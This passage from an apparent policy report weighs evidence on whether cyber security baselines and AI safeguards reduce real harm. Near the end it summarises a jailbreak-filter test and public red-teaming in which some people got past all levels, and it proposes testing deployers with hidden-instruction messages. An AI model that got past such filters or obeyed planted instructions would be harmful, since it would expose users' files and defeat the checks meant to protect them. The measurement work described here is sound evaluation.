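DSIT suspects that non-users felt as secure as users because they were overconfident, but the way the survey recruited respondents may also have contributed. The consultants phoned 8,845 organisations to get 491 responses, and one of the most common reasons for declining was that the person didn't feel able to talk about cyber security. Those who took part were therefore probably more confident than average.

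Users of the scheme did worry more about an attack, rating their concern at 5.8 out of 10, against 3.7 for non-users. The scheme may teach firms about the risks, or firms that already worry may be more likely to join.

The evaluation's closest measure of harm was whether users had noticed fewer incidents since they began using the scheme to manage their suppliers. Only 8% said they had, 35% said they had not, and 57% found it too difficult to say.

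### Evidence on single controls

Research on individual controls is better. Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 studies, 11 from industry and seven from universities, that compared the controls organisations used with the harm they suffered. None was a randomised trial.

The most consistent finding was that organisations that exposed fewer systems to attackers, for example by closing unneeded connections and removing risky settings, had fewer incidents. The next most consistent was that organisations that installed updates faster had fewer incidents. The insurer Coalition found that policyholders running software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to file a claim. These findings support the short government lists, which include secure configuration and updates.

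The evidence on multi-factor authentication is harder to interpret. Microsoft found that it cut the risk of an individual account being compromised by 99%. But the insurance broker Marsh compared eleven controls across whole organisations and found that multi-factor authentication was the least strongly associated with fewer insurance claims.

| Control in Marsh's comparison | Strength of link with fewer claims |
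|---|---|
| Hardening (removing risky settings and features) | 5.58 |
| Managing administrators' access | 2.92 |
| Monitoring laptops and other devices | 2.23 |
| Staff training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 |

Both results could be right. An organisation may protect most accounts but leave one old log-in page open, or it may face attackers who can get round the second factor. Marsh also looked at each control separately, so its high score for hardening may partly reflect how well run those organisations are. The same problem appears in another study in the review, where ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom less often than those without it (69% against 81%), although a log-in check cannot restore encrypted files.

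Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has the control, and that requiring specific controls is therefore unlikely to reduce risk. The first claim is persuasive, but the second doesn't quite follow, because a baseline can specify part of how a control must work. The 14-day limit for updates does this, and speed is what these studies found to matter. Their stronger argument is that if attackers never use 95% of flaws, a deadline for every serious flaw wastes time that staff could spend on the dangerous ones. The US rule of June 2026 addresses much of that objection by taking into account whether attackers are already using a flaw.

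### Whether a requirement lowers harm

A mandate can fail even if its controls work. Firms that never wanted the controls may install them badly. Attackers who can't get into one firm may try another, so certified firms suffer less while the national total stays the same. But a mandate could do more good than voluntary uptake, because it reaches careless firms. In the illustration above, halving the claims of the 10,000 ordinary firms would prevent 50 claims a year, compared with eight among the careful firms.

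One way to test whether a baseline reduces harm is to compare organisations before and after a duty begins, alongside similar organisations not subject to it. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti did this in 2011 for American laws that require companies to tell customers about data breaches. States had adopted these laws in different years, and they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%. However, the laws required companies to disclose breaches, not to take protective measures.

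Hardly any research has used the timing of security baseline rules to measure their effect on harm, and no published study appears to have done so for the Cyber Essentials contract rule, the Essential Eight order or the US defence clause. The 18 studies in Woods and Seymour's review examine controls rather than legal duties.

Such a study could be done in Australia. Its 2022 order on the Essential Eight covered about 100 government bodies and left out about 90. A researcher with ASD's incident records could check whether incidents fell faster in the covered bodies. The numbers would be small, and better monitoring could make a body appear to have more incidents, but the comparison would still be stronger than anything published on the order so far.

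The closest thing to a result comes from St James's Place, a private-sector company that requires Cyber Essentials Plus across its network of partner businesses. It reported a fall of around 80% in security incidents, according to IASME. Careless businesses had to certify along with careful ones, which removes part of the selection problem. But IASME's summary gives no counts, dates or comparison group, and the company may have made other security changes at the same time.

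National totals can't show whether the scheme reduces harm either. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* set the minister's 92% figure beside record levels of attacks, and RUSI, the defence think tank, noted in 2025 that "highly significant" incidents had risen by 50% in a year. But under 1% of businesses are certified, so even perfect protection would barely change the total number of attacks. The scheme has reached about 31% of large businesses, so it might in principle affect the biggest incidents, but many of those are the work of capable attackers, whom the scheme was never meant to stop.

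### Attackers with AI

All of these measurements cover attackers who lacked the AI models of 2026. The Lancaster study covered only attacks that need no extensive specialist knowledge and use tools that anyone can download or buy. AISI's simulated-network tests suggest that AI models can supply much of that knowledge, so attacks that the study excluded as too advanced may become common.

CyberSmart's *2026 Mid-Year Cyber Review* (2026) reports that software flaws overtook stolen log-in details as the most common way in for the first time in 19 years, according to Verizon's yearly study of more than 31,000 incidents. Updates are therefore more important now than they were in the 45 break-ins. This finding doesn't show that AI caused the change.

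Officials have begun to give advice on the assumption that AI leaves less time to install updates, and this was one of CISA's reasons for changing its rule in June 2026. The NCSC had kept its 14-day deadline when it revised Cyber Essentials that April. A firm that installs a fix on day 13 passes its assessment, but it may already have lost its data if an attacker could exploit the flaw the day after the fix appeared.

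The old results probably hold up better for controls that don't depend on speed. An attacker can't exploit a service that the firm has switched off, however capable the attacker's model is, and an account without administrator rights still limits what an intruder can do. This is an inference from how the controls work, though, and nobody has yet published a comparison of certified and uncertified firms facing attackers with these models.

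### What is known about AI safeguards

For AI, most of the evidence comes from tests. In 2025 Anthropic tested a filter on 10,000 computer-generated attempts to get forbidden answers from its model. The filter cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals of harmless requests by less than half a percentage point. The company then invited the public to attack a demonstration version, and four people got through all eight levels within about a week. People who adapt their attacks are harder to stop than a fixed set of prompts, just as real attackers choose which flaws to exploit rather than picking them at random.

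Some developers also measure how their models answer in ordinary use. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an update had made ChatGPT 65% to 80% less likely to give answers that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations, such as those about suicide. This is closer to real life than a laboratory test, but it doesn't measure what happened to the people who read the answers. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial or controlled comparison showing that an AI safeguard reduces real harm.

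Incident records can't show whether AI baselines reduce harm. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor both rely heavily on press reports, so their counts rise when journalists take more interest. Their entries rarely show how many people used the system safely or which safeguards it had. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is much better documented, but a single case can't show how often the missing safeguards would prevent such attacks. California's summary of developers' reports, due in 2027, will cover only a narrow set of incidents.

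To measure whether a safeguard works, somebody would have to record:

- how many people or tasks each version of the system handled, so that incidents become a rate;
- which safeguards were running at the time, with the dates of any change;
- the attempts that a safeguard blocked, as well as those that got through;
- the harm that followed, such as money lost, files exposed or people injured;
- which developers and deployers had a duty to use the safeguard, and from what date.

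Unlike the Cyber Essentials team, AI developers can switch on a new safeguard for a random half of their accounts and compare the two halves for a month before giving it to everyone. If one user in a million suffers a particular harm each month and the safeguard halves that rate, the developer needs about 47 million users in each half to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference. The largest chatbots have enough users for this, but smaller systems such as a hospital's booking assistant don't.

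Learning about the harm is harder. A developer sees the conversation in which someone asks for help writing a fraudulent email, but not the pensioner who loses her savings to it. Banks, police and hospitals hold that information, and matching it to a chat would raise serious privacy problems. Deployers can measure security failures more easily. An employer could require human approval for outgoing files in half its departments, send every department the same harmless test messages with hidden instructions, and compare how many files leave each half.

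A legal duty on developers would be hard to evaluate in any of these ways. If California's law leads a company to strengthen its model, users in Texas and France probably get it on the same day as Californians, which leaves no similar group for comparison. Duties on deployers are easier to study, because a duty can apply to one hospital or agency and not its neighbour.

For rare catastrophes, such as an AI-assisted attack that shuts down a power grid, governments can't wait for enough cases to compare. They have to rely on tests, and on near misses if companies report them.
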